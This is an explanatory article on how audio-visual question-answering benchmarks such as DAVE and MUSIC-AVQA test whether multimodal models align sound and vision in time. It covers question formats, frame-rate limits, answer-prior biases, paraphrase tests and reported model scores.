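# How audio-visual question-answering benchmarks test whether models align sound and vision in time

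## What does it mean to align sound and vision in time?

Audio-visual question answering is the task of answering a text question about a video using both its pictures and its soundtrack. Researchers use it to test omni-modal models, which are language models that take video, audio and text together. A benchmark is a fixed set of videos and questions with known answers, so anyone can score different models on the same material. Some questions are only about what is in the video, such as which instrument someone is playing. Others are about when things happen, including which sounds and visible events happen together and in what order. Knowing this is called temporal alignment. It is hard to test, mostly because a model can often answer a timing question correctly without using the timing.

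A 20-second clip might show a person in a kitchen opening a drawer, slicing bread, rinsing a cup and wiping the counter, for five seconds each. An editor could add a siren to the soundtrack from second 11 to second 14, during the rinsing. *DAVE Diagnostic benchmark for Audio Visual Evaluation* (Radevski, Popordanoska and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design, laying unrelated noises over first-person videos of everyday activity. General knowledge doesn't help a model answer what the person is doing while the siren sounds, because sirens have nothing to do with cups. The only reliable method is to find the siren in the soundtrack and check the pictures from the same seconds.

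### Matching by meaning and matching by time

Aligning sound and vision in time means matching them by when they occur, such as recognizing that a dog barked as a door opened. General knowledge about dogs and doors can't establish that timing. Matching a bark to a dog depends only on meaning, so the match holds wherever in the clip the bark occurs.

*FATE* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes matching by meaning from matching by time with two inequalities. Let $S(V, A)$ be the score a model gives to the pairing of video $V$ with sound $A$. Matching by meaning requires $S(V, A) > S(V, A')$ for any sound $A'$ from a different kind of clip. Matching by time requires $S(V, A) > S(V, A_{\Delta t})$, where $A_{\Delta t}$ is the same soundtrack moved earlier or later by $\Delta t$. Many models meet the first condition but fail the second, because an embedding model reduces a whole clip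 to one list of numbers for the pictures and one for the sound before comparing them, which loses most of the order of events. Guan and colleagues cut ten-second videos into about 17 overlapping two-second pieces and tested whether a model could match a piece of sound to the piece of video it came from. ImageBind, an embedding model from 2023, was right 5% to 7% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

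*AV-SyncBench* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses edited soundtracks to test separately whether models match sounds to their sources and whether they align them in time. It measures how often a model scores the original pairing above the edited one, so guessing gives 0.5. Some edits swapped one voice or instrument for another and kept the rhythm, while others shifted the original sound by 50 to 500 milliseconds. ImageBind scored 0.859 on the swaps and 0.505 on the shifts. SparseSync, whose training targets offsets (the time by which a sound leads or lags its visible event), scored 0.485 on the swaps and a still weak 0.569 on the shifts. Even at half a second, the best of the five models reached only 0.662. The swap scores may slightly overstate the models' ability, since the editing software can leave acoustic traces beyond the change of voice.

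ImageBind and SparseSync are components for other systems and don't answer questions, but the same split appears in models that do. In *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026) moved the soundtrack of DAVE clips by 4 to 16 seconds, so that the added sound fell on a different action. The model they probed still chose the original action more often than the new one.

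### The forms of question

Benchmark designers ask about timing in several ways, and the chance level, meaning the score from random guessing, varies a good deal between them.

| Form | Question about the kitchen clip | Right answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | What is the person doing while the siren sounds? | Rinsing the cup | 20%, with four actions and "none of the above" as options |
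| Sequence | Does the siren start before or after the person opens the drawer? | After | 50% |
| Synchronisation | Are the sound and the picture in time with each other? | Yes | 50% |
| Localisation in seconds | When does the siren start? | Second 11 | About 10%, if one second either way counts as right |
| Absence | What is the person doing while the cat meows? | None of the above | 20% |

A right answer to the co-occurrence question is decent evidence that the model placed the siren in the correct five-second stretch. The wrong options are other actions from the same clip, so recognising the actions is not enough to rule them out. The evidence is coarse, though, because a model that placed the siren two seconds late, from 13 to 16 seconds, would still have most of it overlapping the rinsing. A single right answer also proves very little on its own, since a guess is right about one time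 in five; random answers on DAVE scored 22.4%. The question can also be reversed, so that it names the action and offers a choice of sounds.

Sequence questions tolerate even larger timing errors. A model could misplace the siren by five seconds and still put it after the drawer. It can also answer some questions from general knowledge, such as that people usually rinse a cup before they dry it. Longer lists make guessing harder, since a random ordering of four events has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. *AVTRACE* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding version. Its questions name an event and ask what happens just before or after it, and the model has to give the times of both events along with a description.

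A synchronisation question needs a sound with a visible cause, such as the thud of the drawer. The siren is no use because nothing on screen makes it, so no viewer could tell if it was late. A "yes" is weak evidence that a model can judge timing, because ordinary footage is nearly always in time and a model that has learned only this will say yes to everything. A correct "no" shows that the model can detect an offset of the size in that clip, but a model that notices a soundtrack running eight seconds late may still miss a delay of 0.2 seconds. A question can test more by also asking about the offset. The prompt in *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) asks whether the tracks are in time and, if they are not, the direction of the offset and its size in seconds.

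Localisation questions ask for a time instead of offering options, which removes most of the luck. Scoring a single moment requires a tolerance. If answers can be off by one second either way, a random guess succeeds about one time in ten in the 20-second clip and about one time in thirty in a 60-second clip. Spans are scored by temporal intersection over union (tIoU), the overlap of two spans divided by the total time they cover. If the model answers 10 to 15 seconds for the siren, the overlap with the true span is three seconds, the two spans cover five seconds in total, and the tIoU is 0.6. Answering "the whole clip" scores 0.15. But a model can time the siren from the audio alone, so a precise answer doesn't show that it can align sound with vision. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by naming an event in one modality (one kind of input, such as vision, audio or text) and asking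 for the time and a description of the matching event in the other.

Absence questions catch models that invent a connection because the question presupposes one. The kitchen soundtrack contains no cat, so the correct answer is "none of the above". Because it does contain a siren, the question also tests whether a model can recognise which sound it heard or only notices an odd noise. A model that always picked "none of the above" would get every absence question right, so the absence score means little without the co-occurrence score.

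### What the model receives

An omni-modal model takes in a video as still frames sampled from it, usually one or two per second. An encoder turns each frame into tokens, a language model's units of input. Another encoder turns the soundtrack into tokens, using much shorter slices of time.

Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default and represent each second of audio with 32 tokens, according to Google's developer documentation, *Video understanding*. Recent tests mostly use similar settings. *RVG-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, used a base rate of one frame per second for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 and two for the open omni-modal models. The open models had a limit of 768 frames, so they sampled long videos less often, at about one frame every 1.6 seconds for a 20-minute video.

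The next step is best documented for Alibaba's open Qwen models. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), each audio token covers about 40 milliseconds. The model's software interleaves pictures and sound by cutting the video into two-second blocks and putting each block's picture tokens before its sound tokens. The kitchen clip becomes ten blocks, and the siren starts in the sixth, where its tokens come right after the frames of the cup. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes this layout as keeping the whole sequence in time order while the pictures and sounds of each interval stay next to each other.

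If the model had only the order of the tokens, it would have to work out how much time each one covers. So every token, whether picture or sound, also has a position code that includes a time. A picture token's code also includes its row and column in the frame. Each step of the time code is 40 milliseconds, so a frame and a slice of sound from second 11 are both 275 steps after the start of the clip, and that matching number links them.

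Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) drops the fixed two-second blocks, relies on the time codes directly, and lengthens the audio step to 80 milliseconds. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) doubles the step again to 160 milliseconds. It also puts a written timestamp in seconds before each chunk of video, because the time codes grew too sparse to work well in long recordings.

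Written timestamps seem to help. In *OmniCompass* (2026), adding a timestamp to each frame improved 14 of 15 task scores. For locating events in time, two models that worked from pictures alone gained about 18%, while the two that also had the soundtrack gained less than 1%. It is unclear why the models with the soundtrack gained so little.

### What one frame a second leaves out

Suppose the person finishes rinsing and sets the cup down with a clink at 14.4 seconds. The frame from second 14 shows the cup in the person's hand, and the frame from second 15 shows it on the counter, so the frames establish only that the cup landed between 14 and 15. The soundtrack places the clink at 14.4, to within a few hundredths of a second. If the soundtrack is delayed by 0.2 seconds, the clink moves to 14.6, which fits the frames equally well. Comparing the two can't reveal the delay, however precise the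 audio is, because the frames are a full second apart.

Sometimes the frames do reveal the delay. If the cup lands at 14.9, the late clink comes at 15.1, after a frame in which the cup is already down. When frames are a gap $g$ apart and the delay $d$ is shorter than $g$, this happens for a share $d/g$ of events, which is one in five here. At two frames per second it would be two in five, and the rate must reach five frames per second before a single event always reveals a 0.2-second delay. Repetition helps in principle, since at one frame per second the chance that at least one of ten unrelated clinks contradicts the pictures is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Models may not combine evidence in that way, however, and Guan and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-Omni's two frames per second rule out fine synchronisation altogether.

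Frame rate also affects how much a model uses the video. In *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), blocking the path from the video tokens to the question tokens in a small Qwen2.5-Omni model lowered its performance on a speech recognition task by about 10% at two frames per second, but by only 4.2% at one. Raising the rate to four slightly increased the video's contribution on visual tasks. The experiment did not test offsets, so it supports only the general point about sparse frames.

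Users can change some of this. Google's interface accepts a custom frame rate, and several recent Gemini models have an "agentic" mode that adjusts the rate as the model explores the video. But Google also tells users in its documentation to refer to moments in minutes and seconds, and *RVG-Bench* had Gemini 3 Pro answer in that format, which cannot express a fraction of a second such as 0.2.

### How finely people notice

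Human viewers do much better. *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), published by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets broadcasting standards, draws on tests with viewers in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. On average, people began to notice an error when the sound came about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. They stopped finding it acceptable at about 90 milliseconds early or 185 late. People probably tolerate late sound better because sound travels more slowly than light, so they are used to hearing events slightly after seeing them.

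Those averages are for television, where the standard test material was a newsreader, and the limits differ for other content. Eg and Behne (2015), in *Perceived synchrony for realistic and dynamic audiovisual events*, cite an earlier experiment in which viewers watching a hammer hit a peg did not notice errors until the sound was about 75 milliseconds early or 188 late. For a narrator, the limits were 131 and 258. People can detect delays as short as 20 milliseconds with simple laboratory signals. For speech, *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech* gives a window from about 30 milliseconds early to 170 late, and reports that natural speech contains a range of small mismatches between lips and voice. Sound and vision are therefore "in time" when their offset falls within a range that depends on the content.

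In their own experiment with 19 participants, Eg and Behne found that people detected errors better in 13-second sequences than in one-second ones. They suggest that the longer clips gave people several chances to compare sound and picture, like the ten clinks above.

At one frame per second, a model can place a visible event only to within 1,000 milliseconds, which is eight times the sound delay that television viewers notice and 22 times the sound lead. A 0.2-second delay on a hammer blow is slightly longer than people tolerate, but a model on default settings usually couldn't detect it. So when a model fails a synchronisation question at that scale, the frame rate is the first explanation to consider. The frame rate wouldn't explain a failure on a co-occurrence question about actions that last five seconds.

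### Shortcuts, answer priors and ablations

Even at the scale of seconds, a model may score well without using timing. A unimodal shortcut is a way to reach the right answer from one modality when the question was meant to need two. If the question is "What is making the barking sound?" and the only animal in view is a dog, a model can answer without the soundtrack. Radevski and colleagues found that models did about as well on AVQA, a 2022 benchmark of everyday videos, from the video alone as from video and sound together.

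A model can exploit the answer prior, which is how often each answer is correct in a dataset, without looking or listening. The synchronisation test in *AVTRACE* has 1,000 clips, of which 444 are in time and 556 are not, so answering "no" every time scores 55.6%. A model that scored 53% would do better than random guessing but worse than always answering "no", so 50% is the wrong baseline for that test.

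The usual check for a shortcut is a modality ablation, which means running the same test with one modality withheld and comparing the scores. On DAVE, Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, scored 50.85% with everything and 37.14% without the sound. The drop shows that the model made some use of the sound. But nobody can know when the siren came without hearing it, so the score without sound should have fallen to the 22% expected from random answers. That it stayed higher suggests a shortcut. Radevski and colleagues suspect this happened because the added sounds occur more often during longer actions, which models seem to favour when they pick an answer.

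An ablation also removes more than timing. Removing the siren from the kitchen clip takes away both the fact that there was a siren and the moment when it sounded, so a lower score could come from either loss. An intervention test isolates the moment by keeping the siren but moving it, say from the rinsing of the cup to the wiping of the counter, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

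## How do benchmarks on musical performance test timing?

In a concert video, nearly every sound comes from a player in view, whereas the siren in the kitchen clip works as a test because its source is off screen. Several players often play at once, and they start and stop at different moments, so "who started first?" has a definite answer that a viewer can find by listening and looking. Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios*, chose musical performance partly because other video collections contain a lot of background music and sounds with no visible source.

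MUSIC-AVQA, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 45,867 question-answer pairs about 9,288 videos, which are each about a minute long and cover 22 instruments. Of the videos, 7,422 are YouTube recordings, and 72% of those are duets. The researchers made the other 1,866 by adding the sound of a second instrument to a performance, putting two videos side by side and keeping only one soundtrack, or replacing a video's soundtrack with one from another video. The side-by-side clips show two people playing but only one is audible, so a model has to use the sound to tell which.

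### How a template becomes a question

Li and colleagues wrote 33 question templates (sentences with gaps to fill in) and sorted them into nine types, according to the modality each question should require and its subject.

| Modality needed | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Counting | How many musical instruments were heard throughout the video? |
| Audio | Comparative | Is the piano louder than the violin? |
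| Vision | Counting | How many violins are in the entire video? |
| Vision | Location | What is the instrument on the left of the piano? |
| Both | Existential | Is the violin in the video always playing? |
| Both | Counting | How many instruments are sounding in the video? |
| Both | Location | Where is the loudest instrument? |
| Both | Comparative | Is the instrument on the left louder than the instrument on the right? |
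| Both | Temporal | Where is the first sounding instrument? |

An annotator watched at least 30 seconds of a video, marked the kind of performance and the instruments in it, and picked a question template. Software then filled the gaps in the template, so "Which instrument makes sounds [before/after] the [instrument]?" might become "Which instrument makes sounds after the accordion?" Annotators also chose the answers from a fixed list of 42, made up of 22 instruments, 12 counts, six location words, "yes" and "no". An answer became final once it had two votes.

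Li and colleagues give the chance level as 2.4%, or 1 in 42 possible answers. That is far too low to be a useful baseline, because the wording of a question rules out most of those answers. A question that begins with "Is" has only two possible answers, so guessing between them is right half the time.

The type labels also don't reliably indicate what a question tests. "Are there accordion and violin instruments in the video?" is labeled as visual counting, but it is a yes/no question about which instruments are present. "Where is the performance?" asks whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, but it is labeled as location, along with questions about who is on the left.

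Li and colleagues' "temporal" score covers only three question templates, all about sequence. Other questions that involve timing fall under different categories. The template "Which is the musical instrument that sounds at the same time as the [instrument]?" tests co-occurrence, but they classify it as a location question. Questions about whether an instrument plays throughout are classified as existential, and questions about whether one plays longer than another as audio comparative.

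### The three temporal templates

Suppose a trio has a cello on the left, a flute in the middle and a piano on the right. The piano plays from the start, the cello comes in at 8 seconds and the flute at 20.

The first template produces questions such as "Where is the first sounding instrument?" If a piano on the right plays first, the model has to find the earliest notes, recognise a piano, find it in the picture and answer "right". The second produces questions such as "Which instrument makes sounds after the cello?" The model has to find when the cello enters and then which instrument enters next, in this case the flute. Li and colleagues show a real question like this about an accordion. Their model answered "flute" from the pictures alone, "accordion" from the sound alone, and "trumpet", the correct answer, from both.

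The third template, "Which violin makes the sound first?", is for groups of the same instrument, and the answer is a position or "simultaneously". This template is probably the hardest because two violins sound much alike, so the model has to see whose bow is moving when the first notes sound.

These questions have two weaknesses. One is that most of the real videos are duets. If the only instruments are an accordion and a trumpet, the answer to "Which instrument makes sounds after the accordion?" is almost certainly the trumpet. A model can answer correctly by naming the other instrument on screen, without knowing when each instrument started playing.

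Playing is often visible. A silent video shows when a cellist starts to bow, so a model may not need the soundtrack to answer a question about who started first. Questions about wind players are a better test of whether a model uses the sound. Li, Yang and Brandt (2026) point out in *Query-Guided Spatial–Temporal–Frequency Interaction for Music Audio–Visual Question Answering* that a flautist holds the instrument near the mouth and barely moves, so the picture may not show when the playing stops.

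The results from 2022 suggest that both weaknesses mattered. Li and colleagues trained several existing models on MUSIC-AVQA, and one that used only the pictures and the question answered 60.1% of temporal questions correctly. Their own model, which also used sound, got 63.2%. The best model that used only the sound and the question got 51.6%. These models differ in more than their inputs, so the gaps are only rough estimates of what each modality adds. Still, a gain of about three points from sound is small for questions about when instruments play.

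Li and colleagues also ran a more direct check. Using a version of their model without its component for locating sounds in the picture, they cut each video into segments and shuffled them, which destroys the order of events. Accuracy on temporal questions fell from 65.2% to 63.7%. They attribute the small drop to the model not explicitly encoding order. That is probably right, but it also means a model could answer nearly two thirds of the questions about order without relying much on order. The model also had little detail to work with, because Li and colleagues gave it only one second of video out of every six to save computation.

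### How the answer priors leaked

A model trained on the questions alone scored 54.1% on the whole benchmark and 55.2% on the questions meant to need both sound and pictures. Questions from the same template often had the same answer, which the model could learn during training.

Liu, Dong and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA*, checked each question template for bias. They called a template biased if a single answer was correct in more than 60% of cases for a yes/no question, or more than 50% for a question with more options. Fifteen of the 33 were biased. When the question was whether one instrument plays longer than another, always answering "no" would be right 68% of the time. When it was whether the sound came from the instrument in the video, "yes" was right 90% of the time.

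Some temporal questions were also badly skewed toward one answer. The answer to "Which violin makes the sound first?" and similar questions was "simultaneously" in 74% of cases, because players in ordinary ensemble performances often start together. This is a serious flaw in a test of order, since in most of these questions neither sound came first.

Liu and colleagues made the dataset more balanced by adding questions with the rarer answers. They wrote 182 new questions in which the first instrument does play longer, which cut the share of "no" answers from 68% to 53.9%. For the "which plays first" template, they found 203 more videos in which players enter one after another. They also mirrored videos left to right, so that one recording gives both a "left" and a "right" answer. This produced 713 new questions and cut the share of "simultaneously" from 74% to 41%. It is still the most common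 answer, so a model that always gave it would score higher than one that guessed evenly among "left", "middle", "right" and "simultaneously".

The balanced version, MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, has 1,204 more videos and about 8,100 more questions. More than half of the new videos have three or more instruments, which should help with the duet problem, although Liu and colleagues added them mainly to balance the counting questions. They also found that 13% of the labels they checked for the "voiceover" template were wrong, and that annotators had disagreed about what a "voiceover" was.

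To measure how much the priors had helped, Liu and colleagues trained the 2022 model on a set with the original skew, then tested it on one set with the same skew and one that was balanced. It scored 66.0% on temporal questions in the skewed test and 61.9% in the balanced one, so the skew accounted for about four points. Training on balanced data raised its overall score on the balanced test from 69.4% to 71.2% but lowered its temporal score to 60.0%. The model relied somewhat less on the priors after balancing, but it had not learned to follow the order of events. Liu and colleagues' own best model reached 75.4% overall and 60.6% on temporal questions, its lowest score among the nine question types.

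They also built a stricter test from 1,643 pairs of yes/no questions. The questions in each pair have the same wording but concern different videos, and the answer is "yes" for one video and "no" for the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that always answers "yes" scores zero and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. The best model scored 58.9%. The test is good at exposing priors, but it leaves out the temporal templates, whose answers are instruments and positions.

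### Rewording the questions

Balancing does not change the wording of the questions, which was identical in training and testing except for the words that filled the gaps in the templates. The questions in MUSIC-AVQA use only 93 different words. A model could learn to respond to a few of these words and fail when a question is paraphrased.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced MUSIC-AVQA-R in *Look, Listen, and Answer*. They left the training questions unchanged and ran each of the 9,129 test questions through a paraphrasing tool 25 times. Three annotators voted on every paraphrase, and 92.4% passed. The new test has 211,572 questions and a vocabulary of 465 words. Because it adds no videos, it tests models on many more wordings but on no new images or sounds.

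Ma and colleagues also split the questions by how common their answers are. For each question type they measured how evenly the answers spread, using normalised entropy:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible answers and $p_i$ is the share of questions with answer $i$. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common. A yes/no group with an 80–20 split has a value of 0.72, and one with a 60–40 split has 0.97. Ma and colleagues kept only the groups below 0.9, where the skew is large enough to exploit. Within each group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer, and common otherwise. A model that has learned the priors should do well on the common answers and badly on the rare ones.

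The four audio-visual models that Ma and colleagues retested lost 15 to 22 percentage points in overall accuracy. The 2022 model fell from 71.5% to 52.8% overall and from 63.2% to 39.4% on temporal questions. Ma and colleagues' own model, whose training discourages it from relying on any single modality, did better, scoring 67.0% overall and 50.0% on temporal questions.

The split between common and rare answers shows the effect of priors on counting questions. The 2022 model got 48% of audio-visual counting questions right when the answer was common and 8% when it was rare. On temporal questions, the same model scored 40% on common answers and 38% on rare ones, and several other models did better on the rare ones. The drop on temporal questions therefore probably came more from the new wording than from priors. Rare answers may be no harder on temporal questions because many are names of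 particular instruments, which are uncommon in the dataset but easy to identify on screen.

Some of the fall may also come from the paraphrases. Ma and colleagues print examples for the question about which instrument sounds at the same time as the pipa, a Chinese lute. In several of them, the question is instead which "musical piece" or "musical composition" is playing along with it. None of the 42 answers fits that question, so a person would get it wrong as well.

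### Scores in 2026

Specialised models have since scored higher on the original test. Li, Yang and Brandt's QSTar tracks which sound frequencies are active as well as when, and reached 79.0% overall and 72.4% on temporal questions. Their main ablations remove parts of the model rather than the sound or the video, so they don't show how much those scores depend on having both.

A much larger improvement came in August 2026 with *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (Dehdashti, 2026), which attached the audio encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition system, to a language model that accepts images but not sound. A single layer converts Whisper's output into tokens, one for about every 0.94 seconds of music. The model also receives eight still frames from each video and the question as synthesised speech. It scored 97.3% overall and 92.2% on temporal questions.

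| Model | Reported by | Test questions | All types | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | Li and colleagues | Original | 71.5% | 63.2% |
| 2022 model | Ma and colleagues | Reworded | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o, not trained on the task | Li, Yang and Brandt | Original | 55.7% | 42.6% |
| QSTar | Li, Yang and Brandt | Original | 79.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained on the task | Dehdashti | Original, videos still online | 80.9% | 74.9% |
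| Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B | Dehdashti | Original, videos still online | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B, music removed | Dehdashti | Original, videos still online | 77.2% | 56.7% |

The low scores for general-purpose models are out of date. GPT-4o is from 2024, and neither Dehdashti nor Li, Yang and Brandt tested any omni-modal model newer than 2025. Dehdashti also notes that a model not trained on the task loses marks when its answer is right but worded differently from the one on the list.

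The 97.3% should also be read with some care. About a fifth of the videos were no longer online, so Dehdashti tested on the 7,402 questions that remained. Three training runs with different random starting points scored 91.6%, 97.3% and 99.1%, with most of the variation in the comparative questions. Dehdashti also used results on the same test questions to make design choices, which tends to inflate the final score.

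A bigger concern is that the same videos appear in training and testing. Li and colleagues divided the dataset by question, not by video, and put about 70% of the questions in the training set. If the division was random, with five questions per video, about 99% of test questions would be about a video that also appears in training. Dehdashti used only 8,000 training questions, but if those were drawn at random, the figure would still be over half. A model that has learned in training that the pianist in a video starts alone may not need the audio to answer a test question about who starts first. Dehdashti did not measure how much this overlap raises scores, and it affects every other score on the official split too.

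The model depends on the music. When the music was blanked out and the question kept, its temporal score fell by 35.5 points, while its overall score fell by 20.1. This is roughly a video-only test, but Dehdashti did not retrain the model without music, and a model trained that way would probably score higher than 56.7%. Dehdashti also did not run a matching test with the video removed, so it is unclear how many temporal questions the model could answer from the sound alone.

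When Dehdashti made the audio coarser by compressing the whole minute into 32 tokens, each covering about 1.9 seconds, the temporal score dropped from 92.2% to 64.7%. The overall score fell by almost as much, from 97.3% to 70.5%, and most of those questions are not about order, so the temporal drop is weak evidence that the model tracks when things happen. A version given only the first 30 seconds of audio provides clearer evidence. It lost 6.0 points on temporal questions and 1.4 overall, which would make sense if some answers depend on an entrance in the second half.

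On MUSIC-AVQA-R, Dehdashti tested a model on 3,000 questions with common answers and 3,000 with rare ones. It scored 96.5% on the common set and 95.6% on the rare set. On temporal questions, it scored 87.3% and 91.7%, respectively. Paraphrasing no longer lowers scores much, at least for this model. For the balanced version, Dehdashti cites an overall score of 85.2% for Amuse, a 2024 system built for music.

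These results complicate the argument You, Diao and colleagues (2025) make in *Music Audio-Visual Question Answering Requires Specialized Multimodal Designs*. In their survey, models with dedicated parts for locating sounds in space and time generally beat models without them, and they concluded that music needs such designs. Dehdashti's model has no dedicated part for combining sound and pictures, but it does need fairly detailed audio, so You and colleagues may still be right that the input matters.

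### How much about timing music questions can show

These questions test timing only coarsely. None of the 33 templates is about an offset, and a model can answer the temporal ones despite timing errors, as it can other questions about sequence. Dehdashti's eight frames are about 7.5 seconds apart, so they rarely show which of two violinists began first unless one started several seconds after the other. Since the model scores 92.2% with so few frames, either most entrances are easy to tell apart or the model has other clues.

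Templates make answer priors easier to find. The same question recurs over many videos, so anyone can count the answers, as Liu and colleagues did. This is harder with the freely worded questions that language models write for everyday video. But fixed forms are also easy to learn, and music is a narrow subject with regular patterns, such as players starting together. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model could identify which of two people in a street spoke first.

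A more convincing test would use ensembles of three or more, with entrances at different times, and keep the test videos out of training. It should also repeat the 2022 shuffling experiment, which takes little effort. Dehdashti did not run that experiment, so the model's 92.2% accuracy on questions about order may not depend much on order.

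## Can a model tell which action a sound accompanies?

In a concert video, viewers can see players start and stop, so the picture reveals much of the timing. The sounds that Radevski and colleagues added for DAVE have no visible source, so the picture doesn't show when they occur. The team presented DAVE at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025, after a March preprint with detailed results.

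### How the clips are made

The clips come from Epic Kitchens and Ego4D, two collections of first-person video filmed with wearable cameras. Both include short descriptions of what the wearer does, such as "C opens drawer", with the time each action starts and ends. Radevski and colleagues merged consecutive actions of the same kind. They dropped actions shorter than 1.5 seconds, which are hard to recognise, and actions longer than 10 seconds. They also dropped any action whose description used a vague word such as "something" or "adjusts". From the remaining actions, they took runs of four consecutive actions, with each run lasting up to a minute.

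The four actions also had to be different enough to tell apart. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, to rewrite the descriptions in plain English and score their similarity, and they discarded groups that scored above 0.85. They also used the model to identify what the person was doing in the footage of each action. They dropped the action if the model's answer didn't match the description, which they took as a sign that the view was unclear.

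To add a sound, Radevski and colleagues picked an action lasting at least 3.5 seconds and mixed a recording into the soundtrack during it, loud enough to stand out from the background. The recordings come from 13 classes in a public collection of environmental sounds: dog, cat, crow, siren, car horn, chainsaw, church bells, clock alarm, crying baby, laughing, coughing, sneezing and clapping. They chose sounds that someone could plausibly hear in these settings but that the filmed activities don't produce. Clapping is perhaps the weakest choice, since a person holding a knife in one hand clearly isn't clapping.

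The model then has to pick the action that the sound accompanied, or "none of the above". In one clip of someone working with fabric, the actions are marking a piece of cloth, measuring it, folding the measuring tape and putting the pen on the table. The actions without the sound are the wrong options.

The timing is coarse. Radevski and colleagues list a start offset of 1.5 seconds for the added audio, which probably means the sound begins 1.5 seconds into the action. The shortest eligible action, which spans at least three frames at one frame per second, would then have two seconds of sound.

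### Three kinds of question

DAVE's 2,426 questions are worded identically except for the name of the sound. The model must identify what the person is doing when, for example, a siren sounds in the background. The prompt also includes a warning that the sound may not be in the video, in which case the answer is "none of the above". The three question types differ only in the soundtrack and the named sound.

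| Type | Soundtrack | Sound in the question | Right answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Siren over one action | Siren | That action | 2,022 |
| Absent sound | Original recording only | Siren | None of the above | 189 |
| Wrong sound | Siren over one action | Cat | None of the above | 215 |

Radevski and colleagues call the first type "multimodal synchronisation", but these are co-occurrence questions.

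Because 83% of the questions are about co-occurrence, the overall score shows little about the other two types. A model that matched every sound to its action but never answered "none of the above" would score 83.3%, close to the human score of 84.7%.

### Scores in 2025

The human score comes from five people outside the project, who each answered about 40 questions with no preparation. The sample is small, and if they got the usual mix of questions, only about 16 were about absent sounds. They got about one in seven co-occurrence questions wrong, perhaps because some actions have unclear boundaries or odd descriptions. The highest realistic score on these questions is therefore probably closer to 86% than to 100%.

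| | Overall | Co-occurrence | Absent sound | Wrong sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84.7% | 85.8% | 79.5% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% | 59.9% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.5% | 54.4% | 31.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 46.7% | 42.8% | 78.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.2% | 55.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Video-LLaMA-2 | 31.3% | 36.3% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o pipeline | 27.4% | 17.3% | 60.1% | 93.1% |
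| Always "none of the above" | 16.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

All of these models are now old. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 59.9% of the co-occurrence questions correctly, against 20% for guessing among five options. "None of the above" is never the right answer to these questions, so a model that always names an action would get 25% by chance. That is the fairer comparison for most of the models here.

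The preprint gives separate scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the two video collections, and the table shows their average, weighted by the number of questions in each. Most of the other models also did better on Epic Kitchens than on Ego4D. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, got 58.7% of the co-occurrence questions right on Epic Kitchens and 52.1% on Ego4D. Radevski and colleagues put this down to clearer pictures and better descriptions in Epic Kitchens.

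### Sounds that are not there

When the video had no added sound, Gemini 2.0 Flash still named an action more than nine times out of ten. It got none of the 66 absent-sound questions on the Epic Kitchens clips right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got about two of all 189 absent-sound questions right. The prompt for both models stated that the sound might be missing. Radevski and colleagues think training has most likely taught these models to look for links between sound and picture, but not to recognise when there isn't one.

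Gemini 2.0 Flash did even worse on questions about the wrong sound, answering 2.8% correctly. It could usually tell the sounds apart, identifying the added sound 77.5% of the time in a separate test with four options. But it seems to treat the question's premise as true, so when a question mentions a cat, it picks an action to go with the cat.

The preprint doesn't break down the wrong answers by which action the model chose, though this would help explain them. If it chose the action during the siren, it had located the odd noise but ignored what the noise was. If its choices were spread across all four actions, it may not have used the sound at all.

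Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did far better on absent sounds, with 78.3% correct, but got only 42.8% of the co-occurrence questions right. A model can gain accuracy on the first kind of question and lose it on the second by answering "none of the above" more often, without recognizing sounds any better.

The GPT-4o pipeline works in two stages. An audio model first detects when the named sound starts and ends, or that it is absent. A video model then receives only the frames from that stretch and chooses an action. The pipeline's scores of 60.1% on absent sounds and 93.1% on wrong sounds look excellent next to Gemini's, but it answered "none of the above" to 64.7% of all questions.

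That figure implies that the pipeline answered "none" on about 62% of co-occurrence questions, where the sound was always present. It answered "none" about as often (60.1%) when the soundtrack had no added sound, so that score is not evidence that it could detect absence. The 93.1% is better evidence because it is well above the pipeline's usual rate of answering "none". Perhaps a siren is easier to rule out when there is a barking dog to identify instead.

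When the pipeline named an action on the co-occurrence questions, it was right a little under half the time. Much of the difficulty was in finding when the sound occurred. The audio stage succeeded only 40.1% of the time, even though Radevski and colleagues counted a reported time as correct if it overlapped the true one at all.

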